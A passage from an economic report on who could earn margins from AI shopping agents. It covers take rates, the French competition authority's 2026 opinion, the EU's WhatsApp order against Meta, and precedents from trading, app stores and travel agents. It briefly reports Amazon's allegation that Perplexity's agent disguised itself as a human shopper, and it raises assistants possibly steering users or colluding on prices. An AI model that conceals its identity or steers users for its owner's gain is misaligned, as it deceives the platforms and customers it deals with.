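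OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many suppliers, is the clearest example of a take rate. It keeps roughly 5 percent of what developers spend on tokens through its service, according to Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*. Developers could avoid the fee by opening an account with each supplier, so OpenRouter cannot charge much more than they would pay to avoid that trouble. Falling model prices also reduce its income. On the coding job described above, 5 percent is 68 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 9 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenRouter would have to handle almost eight times as many Sol jobs to earn the same amount.

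### How much agents buy

Forecasts of trade through AI agents are easier to find than measurements of it. The consulting firm McKinsey forecasts in *The automation curve in agentic commerce* (2026) that agents could mediate $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer purchases worldwide by 2030. Miller, an analyst at Javelin Strategy, writes in *Payments Partners With AI* (2026) that even optimistic forecasts for that year give agents a small share of all transactions by value. Miller thinks companies are still mostly building the infrastructure.

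The table shows what various take rates would bring in.

| Purchases per year | Fee of 0.1% | Fee of 2% | Fee of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $3 trillion | $3 billion | $60 billion | $150 billion |
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $100 billion | $250 billion |

If agents handle $3 trillion, McKinsey's lower figure, a single gateway charging 2 percent would collect $60 billion, more than OpenAI's total revenue today. If three gateways competed and drove the fee down to 0.1 percent, they would share $3 billion. The future fee rate therefore affects gateway revenue much more than whether agents handle $3 trillion or $5 trillion.

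McKinsey also uses the word "mediate" broadly. An agent mediates a purchase if it recommends a tent and the camper then buys it on the shop's own website. The agent's owner can charge the shop for the referral but doesn't control the payment. Miller counts commerce as fully agentic only if the agent chooses the item, chooses how to pay and authenticates the payment. Current services do only some of this, so a count of "agent purchases" can be large or tiny depending on which steps the definition requires.

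The little evidence available suggests that few sales are currently made through agents. Shopify was among the first companies to connect merchants to assistants. Before it reported results for the last quarter of 2025, commentary in Fortune (2026) predicted that sales through agents would add very little to its revenue, though they might matter a great deal for its value to investors. This was a guess about an early quarter, and Shopify has since opened its checkouts to many more agents.

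Records of business AI use also show little sign of fleets trading by themselves. Kharazian, in *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026), reports that token use among Ramp's customers rises and falls through the day almost exactly as their ordinary card spending does. A fleet that worked without people would not need to slow down in the evening. Agents that wait for human instructions would produce this pattern, but so would agents that deal with shops and suppliers who keep office hours. The finding covers only one American company's business customers, so it cannot rule out large fleets elsewhere.

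Counts of very small payments can be misleading. A developer who sends one cent back and forth between two of their own accounts 100,000 times creates $1,000 of apparent trade. If the fee is a hundredth of a cent per payment, this costs $10. People do this to test software, and may also do it to make a new service look popular. A useful count would exclude payments between accounts with the same owner and report the number of independent buyers as well as the number of payments, because a million payments from 12 buyers are little evidence of demand.

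### Who sets the protocols

The companies that wrote the main agent protocols have given up different amounts of control over them. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, which lets an assistant connect to outside tools and data, in November 2024. TechBullion reports that Anthropic has since handed it to a coalition under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source software. Google's commerce protocol and the one from OpenAI and Stripe are open source, but that alone does not give rivals a say in the rules.

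Handing a protocol to a foundation makes it harder for the protocol's inventor to change the rules in its own favour. For example, an assistant company might want every merchant to send it a customer's order history along with each delivery date. If the company owned the protocol, it could require this in the next version. If a foundation that included its rivals ran the protocol, the company would have to persuade them. But it could still refuse to list merchants who did not send the data, because the foundation governs the format of the messages, not the assistant.

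Rivals have good reason to cooperate on such formats. If four assistants each used their own format, a shop would need four connections, and small shops might not bother with any. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Splits Big Tech Between Open Alliances and Closed Control* describes some companies forming alliances on shared standards while others prefer to keep control. Miller sees the various protocols as layers of one system that is still being built, and doubts that a single winner will take everything. A shared format makes it easier to move between assistants, which should reduce margins, but it also helps the largest assistant sign up every shop quickly.

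Rules about identity and liability could matter more than message formats. Analysts at the bank Jefferies, quoted in American Banker, expect card networks to register agents, define what counts as a valid purchase by an agent, and decide who pays when something goes wrong. A shop may hesitate to serve an unregistered agent because the shop could lose the money if the customer later disputes the order. The network that keeps the register could then charge for entry or turn an agent away. The agent's maker would have an alternative only if the same shops accepted another network with its own register.

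## What competition authorities and courts have found

In July 2026 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published Opinion 26-A-05 on AI agents. It identified several ways a few companies could gain control over how people reach online shops and services, but did not establish that any company had broken the law. The European Commission and the Italian competition authority have each ordered Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, to suspend its limits on rival AI assistants while they investigate. Official documents contain measured facts, complaints from companies with a stake in the outcome, and predictions about markets that barely exist yet, and these deserve different weight.

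### How the French authority worked

The Autorité opened its inquiry on its own initiative on 8 January 2026. It invited comments until early March, and about forty companies and organisations replied. Its staff also interviewed companies and consulted other competition authorities, including the Italian, British and American ones. In June its board heard representatives of Google, OpenAI, the online retailer Cdiscount, the travel search company Skyscanner and several French public bodies.

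French law lets the Autorité de la concurrence publish opinions of this kind without accusing anyone. The Autorité says it aimed to understand the sector and suggest improvements, not to judge conduct under the French and European rules against cartels and abuse of dominance. Its press release, *AI agents*, adds that the opinion does not prejudge any later enforcement. The opinion therefore neither finds that the companies it names broke those rules nor clears them.

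Much of the evidence consists of companies' replies to the consultation, which the Autorité quotes without naming the companies. One wrote that the main obstacle for an assistant is often getting access to places where users will find it, rather than the model's ability. That may be true, but a small assistant maker that wants a place on Android would say so either way, and readers can't take that interest into account without knowing which company wrote the reply.

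### What the 84 percent counts

According to the Autorité, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026. It took the figure from a French news report on data from the market research company Sensor Tower. Gizmodo gives Sensor Tower's shares as 46.4 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude, a total of 84.4 percent. These three shares alone contribute about 3,030 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, while a market of four equal firms would have a total of 2,500.

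The figure is almost certainly a share of people. Sensor Tower (2026) uses a measure called True Audience, which counts the unique users of each assistant's mobile app and website, not purchases, fees or agents. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month counts as a user, but ten thousand purchasing agents that a wholesaler runs on a rented Claude model probably would not. The Autorité also uses "agent" to include assistants that only converse.

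By time spent in assistant apps, Sensor Tower finds that the top three in early 2026 were ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, with nearly 90 percent between them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, replaces Claude in the top three on this measure. ICLE's January figure for ChatGPT, about 65 percent, was a share of chatbot traffic, so it can't be compared with the 46.4 percent figure to calculate how much ChatGPT lost over four months. But ChatGPT's share of users has declined, falling below half for the first time in March 2026.

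Three companies supply most of the assistants that people use, and the largest is losing share to the other two. This supports the prediction that a few owners will control much of the economy's agent activity, but only if people later let the same assistants trade for them.

### Easy to enter, hard to grow

The Autorité distinguishes between barriers to entry, which stop a company from launching an agent, and barriers to expansion, which stop it from reaching many users. It considers the barriers to entry fairly low because a newcomer can use someone else's model. Amazon's Bedrock service offers more than 100 models and Google's Model Garden more than 200. Even Amazon and Apple, which could afford to train all their own models, use other companies' models in some products.

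A newcomer that rents a model depends on its supplier, which can raise prices or forbid customers to use the model's output to develop a competing model. Governments can also interrupt access. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and lifted the restriction only some weeks later. A French company whose agent ran on one of these models would have had to find a replacement immediately.

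Growing is harder mainly because established companies already have the users. More than seven in ten smartphone owners in France use Android, on which Google can preinstall Gemini. Microsoft can put Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta can offer its assistant to WhatsApp's three billion users. Google has also agreed to supply models for Apple's new version of Siri, which gives it a part in the default assistants on both main phone systems. The companies can also use their users' data to improve their assistants.

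There are several other obstacles. A company with a search engine can find and rank current information better than one without. Large companies can also pay for content, as Meta did when it agreed to pay the publisher News Corp tens of millions of dollars a year. Businesses that change agents have to retrain staff and reconnect their software, and some are tied to multi-year contracts.

Running an agent also costs more than running a chatbot. The Autorité cites a study by the consulting firm EY that put the cost of one answer at 4 cents in 2023 and the average cost of organising a complex task with an agent at $1.20 in 2026. These are different jobs, so the figures don't show that prices rose thirtyfold. The price of a given level of capability has fallen steeply. But a newcomer with a million free users who each request five such tasks a month would spend $6 million a month before earning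 anything.

The opinion also contains evidence that newcomers can overcome these barriers. OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the three largest suppliers without owning a phone operating system or an office suite. Anthropic did so partly by selling its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many people use several assistants, and the Autorité sees no direct network effects of the kind that protect social media companies. Still, OpenAI benefited from being first, and Anthropic has raised more than $100 billion from investors, so their success does not show that a company with modest funds could do the same.

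The Autorité reports that less than 1 percent of web pages in France have the machine-readable data an agent needs to recommend a product reliably. This may overstate the obstacle, because the estimate comes from Mirakl, a software company that published it while launching a product to solve the problem.

### The shopping test

The Autorité also ran an experiment to see which websites assistants rely on when people shop. Its staff prepared 350 questions from imaginary customers who wanted to buy electronics or household appliances, book a hotel or arrange transport. For electronics and appliances, they added 200 follow-up questions asking for specific offers with prices. They put the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs and recorded which sites each assistant consulted and which it cited.

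PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports the results of the test, which ran from 20 to 30 May 2026. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87.4 percent of the initial questions but cited it in only 1.0 percent of its answers. It consulted Wikipedia for 32.0 percent and cited it in 3.5 percent. Gemini's most frequent source for these questions was YouTube, at 19.4 percent. For follow-up questions about offers, Gemini consulted the price comparison site Idealo 87.0 percent of the time and Cdiscount 62.5 percent, far more than ChatGPT did.

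A shopper who checks the links under ChatGPT's answer would seldom learn that the assistant had looked at Reddit. A seller who knows that it does might plant favourable comments there. The assistants also searched differently. ChatGPT made about four searches per answer and often translated French questions into English first, which brought up more English-language sources. Gemini averaged 2.8 searches for an initial question and more than six for a follow-up.

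Across the whole test, the ten most visited sites received only 24 percent of visits, so neither assistant relied on just a handful of sites. Visits were concentrated at the point of purchase. If Gemini stopped using Idealo, the comparison site would disappear from seven out of eight of these answers, which gives Google some power over it even without a fee.

The Autorité cautions that the results are not statistically significant and only illustrate how the assistants worked that month. The test also did not check whether the recommended products were good value or whether any seller had paid for its place, so it offers no evidence for or against steering. The data and code are public, so a consumer organisation could repeat the test with pairs of similar offers and see whether an assistant recommends the one that earns its owner more.

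### How much trade agents could direct

The Autorité estimates that AI agents send less than 5 percent of the traffic that online shops in France receive, but could send 20 to 25 percent by 2030. The current share is small enough that most shops could refuse an assistant's terms. If ChatGPT's share of these referrals equals its 46.4 percent share of users, a shop that left ChatGPT would lose at most 2.3 percent of its visits today, and about 11.6 percent if agents sent a quarter of them. A shop with thin profits could hardly withstand the larger loss, so OpenAI could demand much more from it.

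The estimate for 2030 depends on people wanting to shop this way, and early results are mixed. According to PPC Land, Walmart's customers completed a purchase about a third as often when they had to check out inside ChatGPT as when they followed a link to Walmart's site. Traffic could also become a poor measure of sales, because an agent could buy from a shop without opening its page.

The opinion's other risks are also conditional. Assistants might favour their owners' services or their advertisers, and shops might lose the data they now gather from visitors. Some companies told the Autorité that sellers' software could learn to collude if agents began to negotiate prices. The experiments with pricing agents make this plausible, but the Autorité reported no case in a real market.

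### The six recommendations

Several of the Autorité's recommendations concern the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a European Union law that imposes duties in advance on "gatekeepers". These are large companies that run services, such as app stores and phone operating systems, that businesses need to reach customers. The European Commission decides which companies and services the law covers.

1. Authorities should fully apply existing law. If agents require something new, authorities should try guidelines before legislation, and any new law should come from the European Union.
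2. Competition authorities should watch large technology companies' investments in rival agent makers and their partnerships with them. They should also check whether users can really choose an agent other than the default, and how agents rank what they recommend.
3. The Commission should consider whether the DMA ought to cover the cloud marketplaces where companies rent models, and make sure that these marketplaces treat model and agent makers fairly.
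4. Public bodies should help people compare agents, enforce consumer law, test agents technically and coordinate their work.
5. Companies should let outside agents work with their services, and let users move to another agent without a significant loss of information or functions.
6. The industry should develop the standards for agent commerce openly, so that no dominant company controls them.

The last two are requests to companies, and those that profit from being hard for customers to leave have little reason to comply. The third could have more force. Today the owner of a cloud marketplace can sell its own model alongside rivals' models, and a newcomer's access to customers may depend on where its model appears in the list.

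### Meta's limits on assistants in WhatsApp

The dispute over WhatsApp is the clearest case of a gateway owner restricting AI assistants. It began in July 2025, when Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into Meta's decision to build its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp's search bar, where users cannot remove it. The authority suspects Meta of tying, which means using a strong position in one product to push a second one. According to ICLE, the authority would have to show that messaging and AI assistants are separate products, that Meta dominates messaging, that users cannot get WhatsApp without Meta AI, and that the arrangement can exclude competitors.

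In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar companies whose main service was an AI assistant from using WhatsApp's system for businesses. An airline could still use a chatbot to answer customers, but competing assistants such as ChatGPT could not operate as contacts in the app. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated.

Meta then offered to admit rival assistants for a fee. According to PPC Land, the European Commission concluded in April 2026 that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, later called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors". She did not give the calculation, but a fee can exclude rivals if it exceeds what they earn. For example, if an assistant earns 30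 cents a month from a user and sends that user 100 messages in that time, a charge of one cent per message costs it a dollar.

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). It had not used this kind of emergency antitrust order since 2019. Ribera argued that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted", as quoted in The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026). Such an order requires only an initial finding that the conduct appears unlawful and a risk of serious and irreparable harm, so the Commission has not made a final decision on whether Meta broke the law.

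Meta says that WhatsApp's business system exists for companies to talk to their customers, that general chatbots strain it, and that rivals can reach people without it. Chan reports that Meta announced an appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". The full text of the Commission's decision, summarised in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, rejects Meta's arguments about necessity, technical strain and the fee. The order lasts until the investigation closes or until June 2029, whichever comes first, unless a court or the Commission ends it sooner. Meta risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

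WhatsApp may be an unavoidable gateway for some assistants but not for others. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot have their own apps and many other ways to reach people. ICLE lists smaller assistants, such as Luzia and Zapia, that have no distribution channel of their own. The ban could be fatal for them. Meta AI has attracted little chatbot traffic despite its place in WhatsApp, but this doesn't show that a small rival could do without the app.

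Meta's complaint about subsidy is also somewhat persuasive. If carrying a message costs Meta a tenth of a cent and the assistant's developer pays nothing, Meta loses money on every message, and OpenAI benefits along with the small companies. A fee equal to the cost would have avoided the subsidy, but the Commission would have had to work out that cost, and the small assistants might have closed in the meantime.

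### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon has sued Perplexity, which makes an AI search service and a web browser with a built-in agent. According to ICLE's early 2026 description of the case, Amazon alleges that the agent entered customers' Amazon accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing. This is Amazon's claim, not a court's finding.

The argument for such an agent is that the customer owns the account and has asked the agent to use it, as a person might ask an assistant at work to place an order. Amazon can reply that preventing fraud requires knowing who is using its site, and that it did not agree to deal with a competitor's software.

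The dispute is about whether agents must identify themselves honestly and whether platforms may turn them away. A court or legislature could require agents to identify themselves and still forbid platforms to refuse them without a good reason, such as fraud. If agents must identify themselves and platforms may refuse any of them, a platform can easily block every outside agent. In the bargaining example from *Delegation Rights*, the power to block agents doubled the platform's share of the gain, so access rules can matter a great deal even if fees stay the same.

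### Access to Android and the limits of the Digital Markets Act

The third dispute concerns what an assistant can do on a phone. If only Google's assistant could wake up when the phone's owner spoke, read the screen and press buttons in other apps, a rival with an equally good model would be less useful on Android. The DMA requires Google to give outside companies access to Android features comparable to what its own services have. In January 2026 the Commission opened a proceeding to specify how Google must do this for rival AI services. The proceeding is not a finding that Google has broken the law.

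The main argument for keeping these features closed is security. If an assistant can press buttons in a banking app, a criminal who takes control of it can empty the account. But Google's own assistant poses the same danger, so the argument supports strict checks on every assistant better than it supports a ban on other companies' assistants. ICLE adds that detailed duties can discourage a company from experimenting with new designs.

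The Commission started a parallel proceeding on data from Google's search engine. The Autorité reports that in April the Commission proposed including makers of AI chatbots among the companies entitled to data on rankings, queries and clicks. This could help assistants without their own search engine find and rank current information.

Whether the DMA covers an AI depends on the service that contains it. When the Autorité published its opinion in July 2026, the Commission had not placed any AI service under the law in its own right. Some of the law's rules apply to Gemini where Google builds it into Android or the search engine, but not to ChatGPT, which has far more users. ICLE criticises this as uneven treatment of established companies and newcomers. The difference made sense when phones and search engines were the main gateways, but it will make less sense if people start to reach shops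 mainly through ChatGPT. In April 2026 the Commission said it would look closely at whether the law should cover services such as virtual assistants.

### What the remedies would do to a margin

The earlier example of an established assistant that knows years of its user's history illustrates the economic effect of these remedies. The assistant could charge up to $1.90 for a transaction that cost 20 cents to handle. Data portability, the right to take one's data to another service, lowers the cost of switching. Suppose it reduces the effort of switching from $60 to $1, spread over 50 transactions. Interoperability reduces the assistant's lead in quality. Suppose 40 cents of that 50-cent lead come from phone features that a rival cannot use without interoperability.

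| Remedy | Switching cost | Quality lead | Highest fee | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.20 | $0.50 | $1.90 | $1.70 |
| Data portability | $0.02 | $0.50 | $0.72 | $0.52 |
| Interoperability | $1.20 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $1.30 |
| Both | $0.02 | $0.10 | $0.32 | $0.12 |

Portability may work less well in practice. Anthropic and Google have introduced tools that import the information another assistant has stored about a user. The user pastes a prepared request into the old assistant and copies its answer into the new one. The Autorité points out that the old assistant's owner could instruct it to refuse. The tools also do little for someone who wants to use two assistants side by side, since they would have to keep copying the information across.

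In the table, everyone compares assistants. Suppose again that 60 of every 100 users never look beyond the default and would pay up to $2. Without remedies, the owner charges everyone $1.90 and earns $170 per 100 transactions. With both remedies, it would have to charge 32 cents to keep everyone, and would earn only $12. It earns more, $108, by letting the other 40 leave and charging the remaining 60 the full $2. The remedies help people who shop around, but users who stay with the default pay ten cents more than before.

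This is why the default matters. A phone could ask its user to pick an assistant during set-up instead of starting with one already chosen. In the example, the assistant's owner would cut its fee to 32 cents only if fewer than seven in 100 users still ignored the alternatives. A screen that people click through without reading would not get the share that low, but a consumer group negotiating for many households or an employer choosing for its staff might.

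Non-discrimination rules require a gateway's owner to treat outsiders as it treats its own services. They can stop an assistant from ranking its owner's shop above a better one. They do little to keep fees down, because an owner can charge everyone one cent per message, including its own assistant, and the assistant's fees go back to the owner. To lower the owner's margin, a regulator has to limit the fee or create an alternative to the gateway.

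Open standards can reduce margins only once shops use them. PPC Land reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe have joined the council that steers Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. But a May 2026 scan of more than three million websites found only 26 that had adopted it.

Forcing one company to open its platform to rivals can also give a rival more power over users. If the order against Meta brings many WhatsApp users to ChatGPT, Meta loses control over which assistants people use, and OpenAI gains customers it can later charge or steer. Users benefit as long as several assistants compete for them.

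### The risk of acting too early

ICLE, whose funders have included companies that such rules would bind, warns that authorities can misjudge a young market by underestimating future competition or overestimating how long a leader will last. A rule could then lock in current technology. A law requiring every shop to send its catalogue to assistants in a set format might have seemed sensible in 2025, but by September 2026 agents were using Shopify's ordinary checkout pages through a browser. The subject of the French inquiry also changed, from "conversational agents" when the Autorité opened it in January to "AI agents" when it finished in July.

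Rules can also burden the newcomers they are meant to help. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with 100 million users pays 5 cents per user and one with 100,000 users pays $50. Some companies told the Autorité that compliance costs already favour established firms. Legislators can avoid much of this burden by setting thresholds. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, places its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union.

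Waiting can also do harm, and that harm may be harder to reverse. If the Commission turns out to be wrong about WhatsApp, Meta will have carried some messages without payment for up to three years. If the Commission had waited and turned out to be right, the small assistants might have closed before it acted, and a later fine would not have brought them back. This is a reason to prefer temporary orders about specific conduct to permanent rules about how agents should work. But even a temporary order can create dependence. A company that builds its whole business on free access to WhatsApp has less reason to find other ways to reach customers and will be in trouble if Meta wins.

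## Earlier markets run by machines and intermediaries

High-frequency traders, app stores and travel agents have earned money by acting as intermediaries between buyers and sellers. The traders' profits fell by about three quarters in three years. Apple's standard commission has been 30 percent since 2008, while US airlines cut travel agents' basic commission from 10 percent to zero between 1995 and 2002.

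### High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms use software to buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, these firms did most market making by the late 2000s, which means offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The gap between the two prices is called the spread. Programs often act on both sides of a deal, which makes this the closest precedent for trade between AI agents.

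The brokerage Rosenblatt Securities estimated that high-frequency trading firms made about $4.9 billion in profit in 2009 and at most $1.25 billion in 2012 (quoted in Crossing Wall Street, *Profits from HFT Down 35% from Last Year*). Average daily volume in American shares fell from nearly 9.8 billion to 6.4 billion between those years (24/7 Wall St., 2013). Lower volume explains only part of the fall in profit, because these figures imply that profit per share traded also fell, from about a fifth of a cent to less than a tenth of a cent.

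24/7 Wall St. expected profits to recover once markets became more volatile. It cited a forecast by the research firm Tabb that revenue from high-speed share trading would rise 22 percent to $2.2 billion in 2013, which implies about $1.8 billion in 2012.

Much of the competition is a race to act first. Suppose a dealer is offering a share at £10.00 when a related price jumps in Chicago, making the share worth £10.02. The dealer rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so someone wins even if they all saw the price jump at the same moment.

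Ordinary market data omit failed orders, so they don't show which traders lost a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used about 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. Britain's financial regulator, where two of the researchers worked, used its legal powers to obtain the messages. They covered the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

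Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race when at least two traders acted on the same share at the same price, at least one tried to take the offer, and one succeeded while another failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second trader could not have been reacting to the first, which usually meant within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

Among the 100 largest companies, the average share had 537 races a day, while random timing would have produced fewer than four. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 microseconds, and races accounted for 22 percent of the value traded in these shares.

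Three firms won about 55 percent of races, and six won 82 percent. The same six also suffered most of the defeats, so even the fastest firms could not count on winning any particular race. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for race wins was about 1,300, roughly equivalent to eight equal firms. But the six leaders often profited at the expense of slower traders. They took about 80 percent of the shares traded in races, though they had offered only 42 percent of them.

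An average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in British shares were worth about £60 million a year in total. If the six leading firms collected 82 percent of that, they received an average of about £8 million each, before paying for equipment and staff.

Other investors lost an average of 0.53 basis points on trades outside the races. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so the loss on a £10,000 trade was 53 pence. A household would hardly notice this, but it matters to a pension fund that trades billions. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs, measured by the spread, by 17 percent.

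They also estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The estimate assumes that other countries' exchanges resemble London's and excludes bonds, currencies and futures. More recent data suggest that races continue. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports orders arriving within microseconds of each other at CME, a large American futures exchange, and considers races the leading explanation. CME's public data cannot confirm this because they omit failed attempts.

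Traders spend heavily to capture these small gains. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013) found that trading in a large American share fund rose about thirtyfold when the price of a related futures contract changed in Chicago. A firm with a faster link between the two cities could therefore reach many outdated offers first. Firms have since paid for microwave links, undersea cables, specialised chips and rooftop space at exchanges.

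*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to buy speed because the others do, and investors pay for it through a wider spread. The races can therefore cost investors money even when traders' margins are thin. Electronic trading as a whole still made investing cheaper, though Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the improvement came before the late 2000s.

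### App stores

When Apple opened its App Store in 2008, it took 30 percent of what users paid for apps, and it later applied the same rate to digital goods sold inside them. Google adopted the same rate for Android. At a trial in 2021, an expert witness for Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, estimated that the App Store's operating margin was above 75 percent. Apple disputed the estimate.

Since 2021 Apple and Google have charged many small developers 15 percent, but larger developers have had to fight for reductions. In 2020 Epic added its own payment option to Fortnite, and both companies removed the game from their stores. The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over the App Store contempt finding* reports that the judge in Epic's case against Apple rejected most of its federal antitrust claims. But she found that Apple had broken California law by stopping developers from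 directing users to other ways of paying, and ordered Apple to allow links to those alternatives.

Apple allowed the links and charged 27 percent on purchases made within seven days of a click. On a $10 purchase, a developer that used a link paid Apple $2.70 instead of $3.00. If the developer's own payment firm charged 3 percent, its fee used up the 30 cents saved and the developer gained nothing.

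In April 2025 the judge ruled that Apple had violated her order. From 1 May, Apple could no longer charge for linked purchases in the United States, according to AppleInsider. In December an appeals court agreed that the 27 percent fee violated the order but told the judge to reconsider what Apple could charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025). The law firm Perkins Coie explains that Apple may recover the costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to handle the links, and some compensation for its intellectual property.

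Apple tried to delay the decision on a new fee while it appealed. Justice Elena Kagan refused to pause the ruling, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Supreme Court rejects Apple's bid to pause Epic Games contempt ruling*, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal. Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order* reports that Apple argues a court should not punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order. The Court could decide that question without deciding what commission is fair. By late November, 32 states, Spotify and Microsoft had backed Epic, Levytam (2026) reports in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*.

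Epic did better against Google. Fortune (2025) reports that an appeals court upheld a jury's verdict that Google's app store was an illegal monopoly, and that the two companies then proposed a settlement. Google later announced a 20 percent fee on purchases by users who newly install an app. Developers that use Google's billing system pay another 5 percent in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area, which would bring the total on a $10 purchase to $2.50, compared with $3.00 before. Help Net Security's *Google changes Play Store policies after settling Epic Games dispute* adds that developers in certain quality programmes pay a 15 percent service fee, and that the new terms will reach the last countries in September 2027.

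The settlement did not survive, according to *Third-party app stores coming to Google Play next week*. The judge's original remedies include lower fees and rival app stores inside Google Play.

In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones since March 2024. Apple lowered its commission for developers that accepted new terms, but also charged them 50 euro cents for each yearly installation of an app beyond the first million. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting developers' freedom to tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere.

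Competition between Apple and Google did little to lower the standard rate. Few people carry both an iPhone and an Android phone, so a developer that leaves Apple's store loses most of its iPhone customers even if Google charges less. Courts and legislators have made it easier to avoid the fee, but Apple has twice responded to new rules by adding a charge.

### Airline commissions

Travel agents used to sell most airline tickets and keep a commission from the fare. *The Travel Agency System Today*, a chapter of a 2002 report by a panel created by the US Congress, describes how airlines cut the basic commission rate. The table shows the commission on a $600 domestic round trip at each step.

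| Date | Change | Commission on a $600 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 1995 | 10 percent | $60 |
| February 1995 | 10 percent, but no more than $50 | $50 |
| September 1997 | 8 percent | $48 |
| October 1999 | 5 percent | $30 |
| August 2001 | No more than $20 | $20 |
| March 2002 | None | $0 |

Total commissions peaked at $6.64 billion in 1997 and fell to $3.6 billion in 2001. By June 2002 there were 31 percent fewer agencies than in 1994. The recession and the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused some of the later closures.

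Airlines capped the commission a year before they began selling tickets on their websites, so the internet, the usual explanation for the collapse, doesn't fit the dates well. *Airline Ticketing* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, found that only 7 percent of tickets were sold online in 1999, the year the rate fell to 5 percent. Airlines could already sell by telephone, and they learned from the first cuts that travel agents could not retaliate. Delta announced the cap first and lost no business from agents. TWA restored the full commission for several months, gained no sales and went back to the cap.

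The web then made it much cheaper for airlines to sell tickets without an agent. By 2002 a booking through a traditional agent cost an airline $30.66 on average, compared with $11.75 through its own website. By then, 30 percent of tickets were sold online. Airlines encouraged the shift with online-only fares and frequent-flyer bonuses.

Passengers had never seen the commission because it was part of the fare. When commissions shrank, agents began charging passengers directly. GAO reported in 1999 that about 40 percent of agencies had added fees of $10 to $50 per ticket. *The Travel Agency System Today* cites a consultant who found that passengers accepted fees of up to $25 fairly readily but would probably resist $40. The fees also made the airline's own website look cheaper, so agents lost more customers.

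Large travel agencies fared better than small ones. Airlines kept paying them private bonuses for bringing in many passengers, and the largest agencies almost doubled their annual air sales between 1995 and the early 2000s.

### Booking systems and online agencies

Travel agents found and booked flights through computer systems such as Sabre and Galileo, which charged the airline for each flight in an itinerary. These systems were also intermediaries, and they raised their fees while the agents lost theirs. According to GAO, the typical fee rose from $3.27 in 1996 to $4.28 in 2001, an increase of 31 percent, while general prices rose 9 percent.

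A travel agency usually relied on one system, often under a contract of several years, so an airline had to be in every system to reach every agent. The systems therefore had no need to compete for airlines, but they did compete for agents. The average system's payments to American agencies rose from $22 million in 1995 to $233 million in 2002, so some of the money airlines paid in fees went to the large agencies that could threaten to switch systems.

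The Department of Justice concluded in 2003 that the booking systems had market power over airlines. GAO could not get enough data on the systems' costs to reach its own conclusion. The companies that ran the systems said that bookings had become more complex and needed more computing, even as computing elsewhere became cheaper.

Airlines originally owned the computer reservation systems and used them to favour their own flights. Federal rules introduced in 1984 banned biased displays and required each system to charge all airlines the same fee for the same service. The Department of Justice later found that the rules had ended price discrimination but had not kept fees at competitive levels.

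Online agencies offered a cheaper alternative, but in 2003 they typically charged passengers $5 to $10 per ticket, and airlines still paid the booking system behind most of them. The five largest American airlines created their own online agency, Orbitz, which developed a direct connection to airlines' computers. Orbitz said the connection could save an airline about $12 of the usual $16 in booking fees. *Orbitz*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, put the agency's setup cost at about $150 million and the industry's booking fees at $2 billion a year. At those figures, a 7.5 percent cut in fees would have repaid the investment in a year.

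Large customers can fund a new competitor themselves, as they did with Orbitz, so that it does not have to win them one by one. But complex itineraries still needed an ordinary booking system, and over 60 percent of all bookings went through such a system in 2002.

### Four conditions for a lasting margin

The table compares the cases on four conditions that could weaken an intermediary. It lists booking systems separately because their fees rose while agents' commissions disappeared.

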